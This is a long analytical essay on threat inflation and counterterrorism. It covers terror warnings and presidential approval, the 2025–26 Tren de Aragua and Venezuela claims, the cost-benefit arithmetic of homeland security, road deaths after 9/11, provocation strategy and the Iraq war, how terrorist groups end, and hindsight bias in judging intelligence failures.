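If alarming the public makes leaders more popular, they have a selfish reason to do it. Robb Willer, then a graduate student in sociology at Cornell University, compared the dates of 26 terror warnings with President George W. Bush's approval ratings in 131 Gallup polls between February 2001 and May 2004 (Technology Job Is No Excuse, *Government terrorist warnings boost President Bush’s approval ratings, a Cornell sociologist finds*, 2004). He took the warnings from reports in The Washington Post (The Cornell Daily Sun, *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval*, 2004). The New York Sun's *Election Desk* reports that approval rose by an average of nearly three points after a warning. Approval of how Bush was handling the economy also rose, though the economy had little to do with terrorism.

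The study could not show that officials timed the warnings for political gain. The best evidence that any had tried came from Tom Ridge, the secretary of homeland security in 2004. He later wrote that two cabinet colleagues had pressed him to raise the threat level just before that year's presidential election, and that he had wondered whether their reasons were political. He did not raise it, and both colleagues disputed his account.

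Later studies made the benefit to presidents look less reliable. Davis and Silver used national surveys and a series in Michigan, and found that warnings generally made people more concerned about another attack but did not affect presidential approval. Just after September 11, the people in Michigan who worried most about terrorism tended to support Bush, but by spring 2004 they tended to oppose him.

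In an experiment reported in *The Threat of Terrorism and Support for the 2008 Presidential Candidates*, Willer and Adams (2008) asked a national sample of 1,282 people to rate the importance of some news articles. About half of them also read an article in which officials warned that al-Qaeda was planning an attack on the United States that year, perhaps as large as September 11. These readers became more concerned about homeland security, but overall they were no more likely to prefer John McCain, the candidate closer to Bush's policies. Among political moderates, who made up 40 percent of the sample, the article significantly reduced support for McCain.

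One explanation is that a warning reminds voters of the government's whole approach to terrorism, which helps a president only while they like that approach. The Iraq war had become unpopular by 2008, and it was also unpopular in Spain in March 2004, when voters removed the conservative government three days after the Madrid train bombings. Another explanation is that people rally to a leader already in office, and McCain was not president. Willer told Stanford News (2015) that past research had concentrated on incumbents. Rosenberg cites research in which even a president's rise in approval after an external threat sometimes lasted only a week or two. Leaders therefore have a weaker electoral reason to issue warnings than Willer's first study suggested, though they still have reason to fear blame for a missed attack.

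### Tren de Aragua and the Cartel de los Soles

Tren de Aragua is a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison and spread through South America as millions of Venezuelans emigrated. It extorts money, smuggles migrants and forces women into prostitution. In July 2024 the Biden administration imposed sanctions on it as a criminal organisation. The next month, a video of armed men in an apartment building in Aurora, Colorado, spread widely, and Donald Trump, then running for president, said that gang members had invaded and conquered Aurora. The city's Republican mayor called such claims grossly exaggerated, although the gang did have members there.

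Nobody had a good count of the gang's members in the United States. In October 2024 NBC News reported that the Department of Homeland Security had flagged about 600 migrants with possible connections to it. About 100 of them were confirmed members, but others might only be witnesses or victims. The figure of 600 was as loose as the 2002 figure of 5,000 people with "some sort of connection" to al-Qaeda.

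In February 2025 Trump's State Department designated Tren de Aragua a foreign terrorist organisation. In a proclamation published on 15 March, Trump said that the gang had thousands of members, many of them in the United States, and was waging irregular warfare there at the direction of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He needed the claim about Maduro to invoke the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that lets a president deport citizens of an enemy country during a war or an invasion by a foreign government. The same day, the US government flew more than 200 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador, over half of them under the act.

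Two days later Robert Cerna, an immigration official, acknowledged in a court filing that many of the men deported under the act had no criminal record in the United States. He argued that "the lack of specific information about each individual actually highlights the risk they pose". But a clean record can't be evidence that someone is dangerous, even if it may prove little about a recent arrival. Robert Mueller nearly made the same mistake when he worried about the al-Qaeda cells that the FBI had not found.

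The National Intelligence Council, which brings together the views of American intelligence agencies, assessed the claim about Maduro in a memo of 7 April 2025. It concluded that his government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. Venezuelan forces had treated the gang as a threat, and its scattered cells would have been hard to direct. The agencies had also not seen the coordination and payments they would have expected to detect. FBI analysts partly disagreed, because they thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies, including in the United States.

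The New York Times had already reported that the agencies reached much the same conclusion in February, before the proclamation. The claim that Maduro was directing an invasion was therefore threat inflation, given the evidence available at the time. In May Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting head and his deputy, and her office accused them of politicising intelligence. Leaked emails showed that her chief of staff had asked for the analysis to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. This is better evidence of pressure on analysts than Kaufmann had for Iraq, but the analysts did not change their main conclusion.

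The administration had some grounds for its view, including the FBI's dissent and the murder of Ronald Ojeda, a former Venezuelan army officer who had fled to Chile. Men linked to Tren de Aragua kidnapped and killed him in February 2024, and Chilean prosecutors suspect that someone in the Venezuelan government ordered it. That suggests Venezuelan officials sometimes hired the gang's members, but not that they had sent an army of them to the United States. Judges disagreed about how far to defer to the president. A federal appeals panel ruled in September 2025 that there was no invasion, but the full court set the ruling aside and heard the case again in January 2026.

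In September 2025 American forces began destroying boats that they said carried drugs, and the government said Tren de Aragua members had crewed the first. Trump claimed that each boat destroyed saved 25,000 American lives. About 80,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in 2024, so by his figure destroying four boats would have prevented more overdose deaths than occurred that year. The military had struck about 35 by the end of 2025. Most of the overdose deaths involved fentanyl, which reaches the United States mainly through Mexico.

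The administration also targeted the "Cartel de los Soles". Venezuelan journalists coined the name in the 1990s for generals suspected of drug trafficking, after the sun badges on their uniforms. Researchers who study organised crime in Venezuela usually describe it as a loose network of corrupt officials, with no single leader or membership. But in 2020 American prosecutors charged Maduro with leading it. In July 2025 the Treasury Department sanctioned it as a terrorist group under his command, and in November the State Department designated it a foreign terrorist organisation.

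On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Maduro in Caracas and took him to New York for trial. In a revised indictment released that day, prosecutors used the cartel's name for a "patronage system" run by powerful officials, and no longer for an organisation. They mentioned it twice, compared with more than thirty times in the 2020 indictment. The next day Secretary of State Marco Rubio still called Maduro the cartel's leader, and the government kept the cartel's terrorist designation. Maduro pleaded not guilty on 5 January.

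The revised indictment still accuses Maduro of conspiring to ship cocaine, and it adds the leader of Tren de Aragua as a defendant. Venezuela's former military intelligence chief, Hugo Carvajal, had pleaded guilty to similar charges in 2025. Prosecutors may have dropped the description of the cartel from the indictment because they didn't need it. But they have to prove an indictment to a jury, whereas officials can designate a terrorist group without a trial.

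Kaufmann's account fits only part of this case. The marketplace of ideas worked better than in 2003, but it could not restrain a president who was willing to act without persuading the public. The dissents on Iraq stayed secret until after the invasion, whereas the memo on Tren de Aragua became public in May 2025, eight months before the raid on Caracas, and reporters, judges and opposition politicians used it. In a CBS News poll that November, 70 percent of Americans opposed military action in Venezuela. Trump went ahead without asking Congress to authorise it.

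### The defence of fear appeals

Leaders sometimes have a good reason to frighten people, because people also neglect real dangers. Sunstein notes that people often treat a small enough probability as zero. In one study he cites, 90 percent of participants said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip. But over a lifetime of 50,000 trips, the total risk would be about 1 in 80. Sunstein therefore advises a government that wants people to worry more about a real danger to describe the worst case instead of reciting statistics.

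Rosenberg gives examples of fear appeals that achieved something useful. In 1947 President Harry Truman wanted to send money to Greece and Turkey to help them resist communism, but Americans were tired of foreign commitments. A senior senator reportedly told him to "scare the hell out of the American people". Truman described a worldwide communist threat, and Congress funded aid to both countries and then the reconstruction of western Europe. Ten years later, President Dwight Eisenhower's administration used alarm about Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, to get a large education bill through Congress.

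Truman then couldn't control the fear he had encouraged. Republicans asked why he wasn't doing more to stop communism in China if it was a threat everywhere. To protect his plans for Europe, he approved money for the Chinese Nationalists in 1948, although he had called such aid "pouring money down a rat hole". The Nationalists lost anyway. Rosenberg writes that the accusation of having "lost" China later weighed on President Lyndon Johnson when he decided to stay in Vietnam.

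Rosenberg concludes that leaders should never knowingly inflate a threat, and that even sincere warnings can get out of control. She recommends describing a danger as accurately and narrowly as possible. That is good advice, but accurate numbers only partly counteract strong emotions. Sunstein cites a study in which people's outrage about nuclear waste affected their sense of danger almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in the actual risk. Adding comparisons with ordinary risks reduced the effect of outrage, but it was still nearly as large as that of a 2,000-fold difference.

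Fear appeals do not always work well for distant dangers, although the case for using them is strongest there because people would otherwise ignore the danger. Rosenberg finds that decades of frightening messages about climate change have not produced action on the same scale, partly because the problem has no single enemy and seems too large to solve. An armed group gives people someone to fear and be angry at, so alarm about it spreads more easily, even when the danger is small.

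## How an excessive response does harm and can strengthen the group

When people fear an armed group, they expect their government to act. The government may then spend far more than the group could ever have cost. It may also respond so violently that more people join the group, which can make the danger as great as officials had claimed.

### What extra security has to prevent

John Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, asked whether the money the United States had added to domestic security since 2001 was well spent. They calculate the yearly benefit of a security measure as:

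(successful attacks per year without it) × (loss per attack) × (share of the risk it removes)

The measure is worth having if this is more than its yearly cost. By 2009 federal, state and local governments were spending about $75 billion a year more than in 2001. John Mueller and Stewart assume that older defences and a more watchful public removed 50 percent of the risk, and that the extra money removed another 45 percent, which they consider generous. If each attack costs $100 million, the spending breaks even at

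$75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year.

That is how many attacks would have to succeed each year in a country with no defences. The extra spending would have to prevent 750 of them, or about two a day. If each attack did more damage, the spending would have to prevent fewer.

| Loss from one attack | Example | How often it would have to happen in a country with no defences |
|---|---|---|
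| $100 million | A car bomb like the one that failed in Times Square in 2010 | 1,667 times a year |
| $5 billion | The London bombings of 2005 | 33 times a year |
| $200 billion | The September 11 attacks | 5 times in 6 years |
| $5 trillion | A nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal, New York | Once in 30 years |
| $8.2 trillion | The September 11 attacks and the wars that followed | Once in 49 years |

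The last row is an addition to their table. It uses an estimate of $8 trillion for the wars and makes the spending look far more reasonable than the row for September 11 alone does.

The answer therefore depends heavily on the worst attack anyone includes. Suppose that a country with no defences would suffer ten $100 million attacks a year, a London-sized attack every two years and another September 11 every twenty. Its expected loss is $13.5 billion a year, and removing 45 percent of that is worth about $6 billion, a twelfth of the cost. Now add a 3 percent yearly chance of a nuclear bomb in New York. The benefit rises to about $74 billion, and the spending almost breaks even. But nobody knows whether the right figure is 3 percent or a thousandth of that. (Statisticians call harm heavy-tailed when rare, extreme events dominate the total like this.)

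John Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who fears a nuclear bomb should spend money on preventing nuclear terrorism, and anyone who fears another costly war should try to prevent overreaction. This is persuasive because the formula applies the same 45 percent to every kind of attack, but most of the money went on protection against much smaller attacks, and a guard at a shopping centre does nothing to secure a stockpile of uranium.

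Attacks may have been rare only because counterterrorism spending worked. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (John Mueller and Stewart, 2014) examines 54 cases of Islamist plots or attacks in the United States since September 2001, which had killed 19 people. Mueller and Stewart accept that more of the plots would have succeeded without the spending, but doubt that many would have cost as much as $500 million. They also cite 2009 insurance prices, which implied that a large property had less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of being attacked each year. That evidence is weaker because the government had promised to cover part of insurers' losses.

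The same arithmetic supports some counterterrorism spending. The FBI was spending about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If that removed 90 percent of the risk, it would pay for itself as long as an attack like September 11 would otherwise happen at least once every 60 years. John Mueller and Mark Stewart also think hardened cockpit doors are worth their cost. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's counterterrorism effort but reduced the risk very little.

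The Department of Homeland Security often avoided such comparisons. To decide which sites to protect, it scored each one out of 80 for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and out of 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two scores. A stadium with scores of 70 and 0 would rank above a station with scores of 40 and 20, even if nobody would ever attack the stadium. Multiplying the scores would have ranked the stadium below the station, because the stadium's total would be zero.

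### Deaths on the roads and in the wars

Frightened people can put themselves in more danger. After September 11 many Americans stopped flying, and some of them drove instead, which is much riskier. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) estimated how many died as a result. He compared fatal crashes in the twelve months from October 2001 with the monthly averages for 1996 to 2000, adding nine a month to those averages because crashes had been slightly more common in early 2001. He found 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected, or 1,595 deaths at 1.06 deaths per crash. That is six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. The excess disappeared after a year, when the growth in driving also slowed.

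Gigerenzer warned that he could not rule out every other explanation, and critics soon offered some. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes the dispute. Su and colleagues pointed out that Americans typically drove about 2.9 percent more each year, almost exactly the increase Gigerenzer had found for late 2001. They found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where police also issued more citations for driving under the influence of drink or drugs. They suggested that the stress of the attacks had made people drive badly.

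In 2012 Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied with figures for each state. In late 2001 the distance driven per person rose by about 27 miles a month, compared with 10 in earlier years. Driving increased most where people had plenty of highways and cars, and deaths increased with driving but not with closeness to New York. This pattern counts against stress as the main cause. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* asks whether Gigerenzer committed the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from totals. The state figures do not fully answer that critique, because they are also totals and cannot show that the people who died would otherwise have flown.

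Estimates for the last three months of 2001 alone range from about 350 extra road deaths to more than 1,000. Fear of flying probably led to hundreds of deaths, but the figure of 1,595 is much less certain than it looks. The effect also depends on how else people can travel. After the Madrid bombings, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months but did not drive more. After the London bombings, Ayton and colleagues found that Underground journeys were 7 percent lower than expected and cycling was 11 percent higher. They estimate that an extra 214 cyclists were hurt or killed in the second half of 2005.

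Most of this harm came from travellers' own choices, but governments can add to it. John Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that airport security delays caused 500 extra road deaths a year by leading people to drive instead of fly. Over a decade, that would exceed the toll of September 11. Gigerenzer found no excess after September 2002, but the estimate implies only about 40 extra deaths a month, which would be hard to detect among 2,500 to 3,500 monthly fatal crashes.

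The wars did far more harm. Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, estimates that the post-9/11 wars cost about $8 trillion, excluding future interest on the money borrowed. The project's director, Savell, explains in *Reflecting on 25 Years of Forever Wars Post-9/11* that the figure covers late 2001 to 2022 and includes decades of care for veterans. If another September 11 would cost $200 billion, the wars would have had to prevent 40 such attacks just to recover the money.

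Savell wrote in September 2026 that the death toll in the main war zones could be more than 4.5 to 4.7 million, though nobody knows the precise number. According to Democracy Now!'s *4.7 Million Dead, $8 Trillion* (2026), nearly a million people died directly from the violence, at least half of them civilians, and another 3.8 million died from indirect causes such as famine and lasting illness. Researchers estimated the indirect deaths by assuming about four for each direct death, a ratio based on earlier wars. A ratio of two would lower the total by nearly two million.

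These deaths also cannot all be attributed to American overreaction. Costs of War's *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* defines the wars broadly, as American-led operations and other programmes that grew out of George W. Bush's "Global War on Terror". The death toll includes people killed by every side, and the wars in Syria and Yemen had causes of their own. But the deaths in Iraq alone far exceed the number of people jihadists have killed in the West.

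### How provocation works

Some groups attack because they want an excessive response. *Rational Extremism* (Lake, 2002) describes extremists as people whose aims few in their society share and who are far too weak to achieve them. They attack a stronger state, hoping it will hit back so hard that it hurts the population around them. Some of the victims want revenge. Others had been willing to compromise with the state but now conclude that it would never have offered acceptable terms. Both have new reasons to support the extremists, who gain recruits and money.

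Lake writes the condition for provocation to benefit a group as *p* > *q* + *b* + *a*. Suppose a group wants a province and could expect to win a share *q* of it by fighting today. The state would lose *b* in the war, so it would give up as much as *q* + *b* to avoid it. The group loses *a* from the violence. Provocation benefits the group if the share *p* that it could win after gaining supporters is greater than the best deal it could get now plus its loss from the violence. A group that starts with almost nothing does not need to gain much. If *q* is 5 percent of the province's value, *b* is 3 percent and *a* is 1 percent, then *p* only has to exceed 9 percent.

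The state has to choose between destroying more of the group and keeping the support of everyone else. In a hypothetical group of 100 fighters, careful arrests might remove 30 and anger 5 people into joining, leaving 75. Air strikes might remove 60 but anger 90 people into joining, leaving 130. An official who counted only dead and captured fighters would think the air strikes had worked twice as well.

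In *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), Kydd and Walter argue that provocation succeeds against governments capable of "middling levels of brutality". A government willing to commit genocide would destroy the people the group hopes to recruit, while one that strictly respects human rights cannot be provoked into indiscriminate punishment. Spain, which fell between these extremes, answered attacks by the Basque separatist group ETA for years by repressing the wider Basque community, and many Basques who disliked ETA's violence turned against the government.

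Kydd and Walter think democracies may be especially easy to provoke, because frightened voters can't see the most precise methods, such as infiltrating a cell. An air strike shows them that the government is acting. Kydd and Walter recommend hitting the attackers and their immediate backers while harming as few other people as possible, which takes very good intelligence. They also accept that a large military response can make a country safer even if it radicalises some moderates, provided it destroys the group's leadership or deters other groups.

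Provocation also fails when the state treats the attack as an ordinary crime. Timothy McVeigh bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 and killed 168 people. Lake writes that McVeigh expected a crackdown that would make ordinary Americans rise up against their government. The police arrested him, a jury convicted him, and no uprising followed.

Restraint has risks too. John Mueller and Stewart argue that voters will tolerate a mild response, citing President Ronald Reagan, who withdrew American troops from Lebanon after a bomb killed 241 of them in 1983 and won re-election the next year. But in 1996 Osama bin Laden cited the same withdrawal as proof that Americans would give up if enough of them died. Kydd and Walter use the term attrition for a strategy in which a group tries to inflict so much harm that a state abandons a policy. A state that hunts down the attackers without punishing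 their neighbours does not give in to attrition or provocation.

It is unclear which of these strategies bin Laden was following on September 11. In 2004 he boasted that it had been easy to provoke the Bush administration, but by then he had good reason to present the wars as his own plan. The scholar Nelly Lahoud, who studied the letters that American commandos took from bin Laden's house in 2011, concluded that he had expected the United States to pull out of the Middle East and had not foreseen a long war. A state can strengthen its enemy by overreacting even if the enemy did not intend to provoke it.

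### Iraq and the group the invasion was meant to prevent

In early 2002, Lake thought the United States had avoided the trap in Afghanistan because it had relied on Afghan allies and had broad foreign support. He warned that widening the war to countries such as Iraq could drive moderates towards the extremists.

On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that there was a "sinister nexus" between Iraq and al-Qaeda. He named Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian militant who had spent time in Baghdad in 2002 and had associates in a part of northern Iraq that Saddam Hussein did not control. Zarqawi had dealings with al-Qaeda but had not joined it. Powell also said that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use chemical weapons. That claim came from a prisoner whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had suspected a year earlier of misleading his interrogators.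 After the war, the Senate intelligence committee found that Hussein had distrusted al-Qaeda and had tried to capture Zarqawi.

The invasion the next month removed the government that had been looking for Zarqawi. In May 2003 the American occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army and barred senior members of Hussein's party from public jobs. This left hundreds of thousands of people out of work, many of them angry and trained to fight. That August Zarqawi's followers bombed the United Nations headquarters in Baghdad and a Shia shrine in Najaf.

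In a letter that American forces intercepted early in 2004, Zarqawi explained that he wanted to attack Iraq's Shia majority until they took revenge on the Sunni minority, who would then need the jihadists' protection. He was trying to provoke the Sunnis' neighbours rather than a government. In October 2004 he swore allegiance to bin Laden, and his group became al-Qaeda in Iraq. The invasion was partly meant to prevent an alliance between Saddam Hussein's government and al-Qaeda, but 19 months after American troops arrived, Iraq had a real al-Qaeda branch.

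Al-Qaeda in Iraq helped to start a sectarian civil war. In The Lancet, Hicks and colleagues counted 1,003 suicide bombings that harmed civilians in Iraq between 2003 and 2010, killing about 12,000 of them. Al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out many of these bombings, though not all. In April 2006 American intelligence agencies judged that the Iraq conflict had become a "cause célèbre" for jihadists and was winning them supporters. Kydd and Walter cite an earlier report from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which found that the invasion had greatly helped al-Qaeda to recruit and raise money.

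The analyst Nawaf Obaid studied nearly 300 Saudis caught trying to join the fighting in Iraq and found that few had any known links to militants before the war. For most of these recruits, the war seems to have been the reason they took up arms. This is evidence against the argument, made by supporters of the invasion, that the foreign fighters were already extremists and would have attacked somewhere else, though some, including Zarqawi, were extremists before the war.

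Others blame the occupation more than the invasion. If the Americans had kept the Iraqi army together and sent enough troops to maintain order, Zarqawi might have found far fewer allies. This is plausible, but it does not make the invasion harmless, because any invasion that removed Hussein risked a disorderly occupation. The historians Samuel Helfont and Michael Brill, who worked in the captured archives of Hussein's government, found little sign that he had encouraged jihadists, which weakens the claim that his promotion of Islam in the 1990s led to the insurgency.

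The invasion explains al-Qaeda in Iraq better than it explains its successor, the Islamic State. By 2010 American and Iraqi forces had killed or captured most of the group's leaders. It recovered after civil war broke out in Syria in 2011 and Iraq's Shia-led government alienated many Sunnis. President Barack Obama was right in 2015 to call the Islamic State an unintended consequence of the invasion, but the group's capture of Mosul also depended on what other people did in the eleven years after the invasion.

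The alleged link to al-Qaeda was also only part of the case for war, and Bush's advisers had wanted to overthrow Hussein before September 11. The invasion might have happened even without that claim. Threat inflation therefore helped to create a real threat in this case, but was probably not enough on its own.

### Firm action and how terrorist groups end

Force did weaken al-Qaeda itself. The invasion of Afghanistan deprived the network of its camps and its host government. In 2003, Pakistani and American agents captured Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks. Drone strikes later killed so many members in Pakistan's tribal areas that bin Laden wrote to a deputy in 2010 about moving people out. American commandos killed bin Laden in May 2011.

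*How Safe Are We?* (John Mueller and Stewart, 2016) cites an analysis that found al-Qaeda's central leadership controlled only two major plots against the West after September 11, both of which failed. The count seems low, since it leaves out Najibullah Zazi's al-Qaeda plot against the New York subway. Mueller and Stewart also describe the leadership as "isolated and under siege". If the siege kept al-Qaeda from organising more attacks, the group's poor record is partly evidence that firm action worked.

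Al-Qaeda in Iraq lost ground when Sunni tribes, tired of its murders and its attempts to rule them, began turning against it in 2006. American troops then paid and protected the tribal fighters. The jihadists had driven moderates to the other side by being so brutal, which is the same mistake that armed groups try to provoke governments into making.

For *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), Jones and Libicki compiled a list of 648 terrorist groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. Of these, 268 had ended in a way that also stopped most of their members from using terrorism. About 135 more had split up or merged, and their members fought on under other names. Jones and Libicki judged the main reason each of the 268 groups ended.

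| Main reason the group ended | Share of the 268 groups |
|---|---|
| It turned to politics or other non-violent means | 43% |
| Police and intelligence services arrested or killed key members | 40% |
| It achieved its aims | 10% |
| Military force defeated it | 7% |

Policing worked against the Black Liberation Army, for example, which ambushed American police officers about 20 times in the early 1970s. By 1974 the police had put 18 of its members in prison, and the group did little afterwards. Political settlements worked best with groups that had narrow aims. Jones and Libicki thought a settlement with al-Qaeda was impossible because it wanted to overthrow several governments and unite Muslims under one state. They recommended relying mainly on police and intelligence work, and leaving most of the fighting against insurgencies to local armies.

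These percentages don't measure how well each method works, only how groups ended. Suppose police face 90 groups, the army faces 10, and each defeats half of its opponents. The police will account for 45 of the 50 defeats, though the two methods are equally effective. Governments tend to send armies against the largest groups, which are hardest to beat. Among groups involved in insurgencies, Jones and Libicki attribute 19 percent of endings to military force in one passage and 25 percent in another, both much higher than the overall 7 percent. Assigning each ending one main reason can also hide the contribution of force, because a group may negotiate only after an army has worn it down.

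In 2008 Jones and Libicki considered al-Qaeda strong and competent, and noted that it had been involved in more attacks since September 11 than before. They wrote this three years before bin Laden's death and counted attacks around the world, so their assessment is compatible with a decline in the leaders' ability to strike the United States.

Jones and Libicki were more reassuring about the long run. No religious group on their list had ended by winning, and they put al-Qaeda's chance of overthrowing a government close to zero. Al-Qaeda has still not done so, but other religious groups have. The Taliban recaptured Afghanistan in 2021, and in December 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which began as al-Qaeda's Syrian branch but later broke with it, led the rebels who overthrew President Bashar al-Assad.

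## How hindsight changes the verdict on past warnings

Jones and Libicki's 2008 reassurance about religious groups looks careless now that two such groups have taken power. Whether it was careless depends on what they could have known at the time, and people who know the outcome judge this poorly.

### Fischhoff's experiments

Baruch Fischhoff published the classic evidence on hindsight in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of that paper, describes three experiments. In the first, students read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about. One passage described a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas were few but brave and knew the mountains, while the British commanders were used to fighting on plains. The students then assigned probabilities adding up to 100 percent to four possible endings.

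One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence in which they were told that one of the endings had really happened, with a different ending for each group. The British actually won, so three of the four sentences were false.

| Ending | Average probability from students who did not know the ending | Average probability from students who believed this ending had happened |
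|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different stories, which gave him 24 comparisons like these. In all 24, students gave an ending a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. They also weighed the evidence differently depending on which ending they believed. Those who believed the British had won thought it important that British officers had learned caution from early defeats, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave this much less weight.

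In the second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students the endings but asked them to answer as if they didn't know them. Their answers still rose by an average of 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed what people who didn't know the ending would say, and they overestimated by 8.7 points. So people tend to think they would have seen an event coming, and that others should have. In the second experiment, however, the Gurkha story showed little effect, and Fischhoff could suggest no reason except chance.

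Learning from an outcome can be reasonable. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four similar wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas win a fifth war, the judge should think them somewhat more likely to win a sixth. But the judge learns nothing from the fifth war about what people could have known before it started.

### How large the bias is

In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling students that an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it, on average. A shift of that size would make an attack that looked 10 percent likely beforehand look about 18 percent likely afterwards. This distortion is real, but it would not make an unforeseeable attack look obvious. Only about 2 percent of the students who believed an ending had happened called it certain. Officials who dismiss all criticism as hindsight therefore overstate how much this bias can explain.

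Later research also points to a modest effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of only 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, which is about the same size on another scale. At that size, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias. The effect was smaller for real events than for general-knowledge questions, and it was just as large in studies that tried to reduce it as in the others.

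Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a successful replication by Chen and colleagues (2021) of his second experiment, with 890 participants and a difference of 0.60. But *Hindsight Bias*, by Seda and colleagues (2025), reports no significant difference in the same experiment with 431 Brazilians. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* quotes Blank and colleagues, who concluded in 2026 that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is.

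Some evidence points to hindsight bias about terrorism in particular. In *Hindsight-Choice Bias in Combating Terrorism*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2004) asked people how the September 11 attacks had changed their estimates of the risk. More than half said their estimates had not risen, although such a rare and uncertain event should have raised almost anyone's. Some may really have been worried already, but probably not half the public. According to *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, no American polling organisation seems to have asked about terrorism in a major national survey in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001.

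For *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (2005), Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues questioned a national sample in late 2001 and again a year later, so they could compare people's memories of their earlier judgements with their original answers. People's judgements had changed, but they misremembered their earlier ones. Fischhoff advised judging past decisions from historical records instead of memory (Medical News Today, 2005).

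Hindsight also affects which records investigators read. Everyone in Fischhoff's first experiment read the same 150 words, but after a real disaster investigators choose from many thousands of documents, and they choose the ones that fit what happened.

### Signals, noise and inevitable failures

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter described this problem in a 1962 book on the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. She distinguished "signals", the clues that point to a particular danger, from "noise", the irrelevant or misleading information around them. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote. In 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and some showed an interest in the ships at Hawaii, but others suggested an attack on Southeast Asia or Siberia. Officials thought Southeast Asia was the most likely target, and Japan did attack there within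 hours of Pearl Harbor.

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports in a year, and 20 of them concern a real plot. Its analysts have time to follow up 500, and they are skilled enough to be five times as likely to pick a real report as a false one. They will still pick only about 5 of the 20, along with 495 that lead nowhere. After the attack, an investigator can read the 20 real reports together, without the other 9,980, and ask how anybody could have missed them.

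Richard Betts, who defended the Iraq estimate as reasonable, thinks no reform can prevent all intelligence failures. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argues that evidence is ambiguous, that leaders often hear correct warnings and dismiss them, and that reforms decay once the shock has passed. The usual remedies also cause new problems. If analysts always report the worst case, leaders learn to ignore them, and if an official is assigned to argue against the majority, the dissent soon becomes a ritual. Betts also repeats a story about a British Foreign Office man who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and said, "I was only wrong twice." His record was excellent by simple count, but he missed both world wars.

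Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws a paradox from Betts's work: accurate signals always exist before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. If so, finding an accurate signal in the files afterwards proves little, because investigators would find one after any failure. But Betts's argument is about failures in general, and officials can still be at fault for a particular one.

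### What officials heard before September 2001

American officials received many warnings about al-Qaeda before the September 11 attacks. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, the CIA gave the president more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden between 20 January and 10 September 2001. On 24 May, officials were handling alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and a possible cell in Canada. That summer, reports warned of attacks in Saudi Arabia, Israel, Bahrain, Kuwait, Yemen and perhaps Rome. Few gave a time, place or method, and most concerned targets abroad. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, testified that there were tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of terrorist warnings of all kinds. The Commission could not tell whether even the most dramatic reports of that summer were connected to the September 11 plot.

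The best-known warning, the president's daily brief of 6 August, was headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", but some of its contents were misleading. The brief mentioned recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York, but the FBI concluded that the men in question had probably been tourists taking photographs. It also said that the FBI was conducting about 70 investigations related to bin Laden, which President George W. Bush found heartening. That number was padded, because it counted individuals as separate investigations and included several closed cases and a dead man. The padding made the country look better protected, whereas padded figures usually make a threat look larger.

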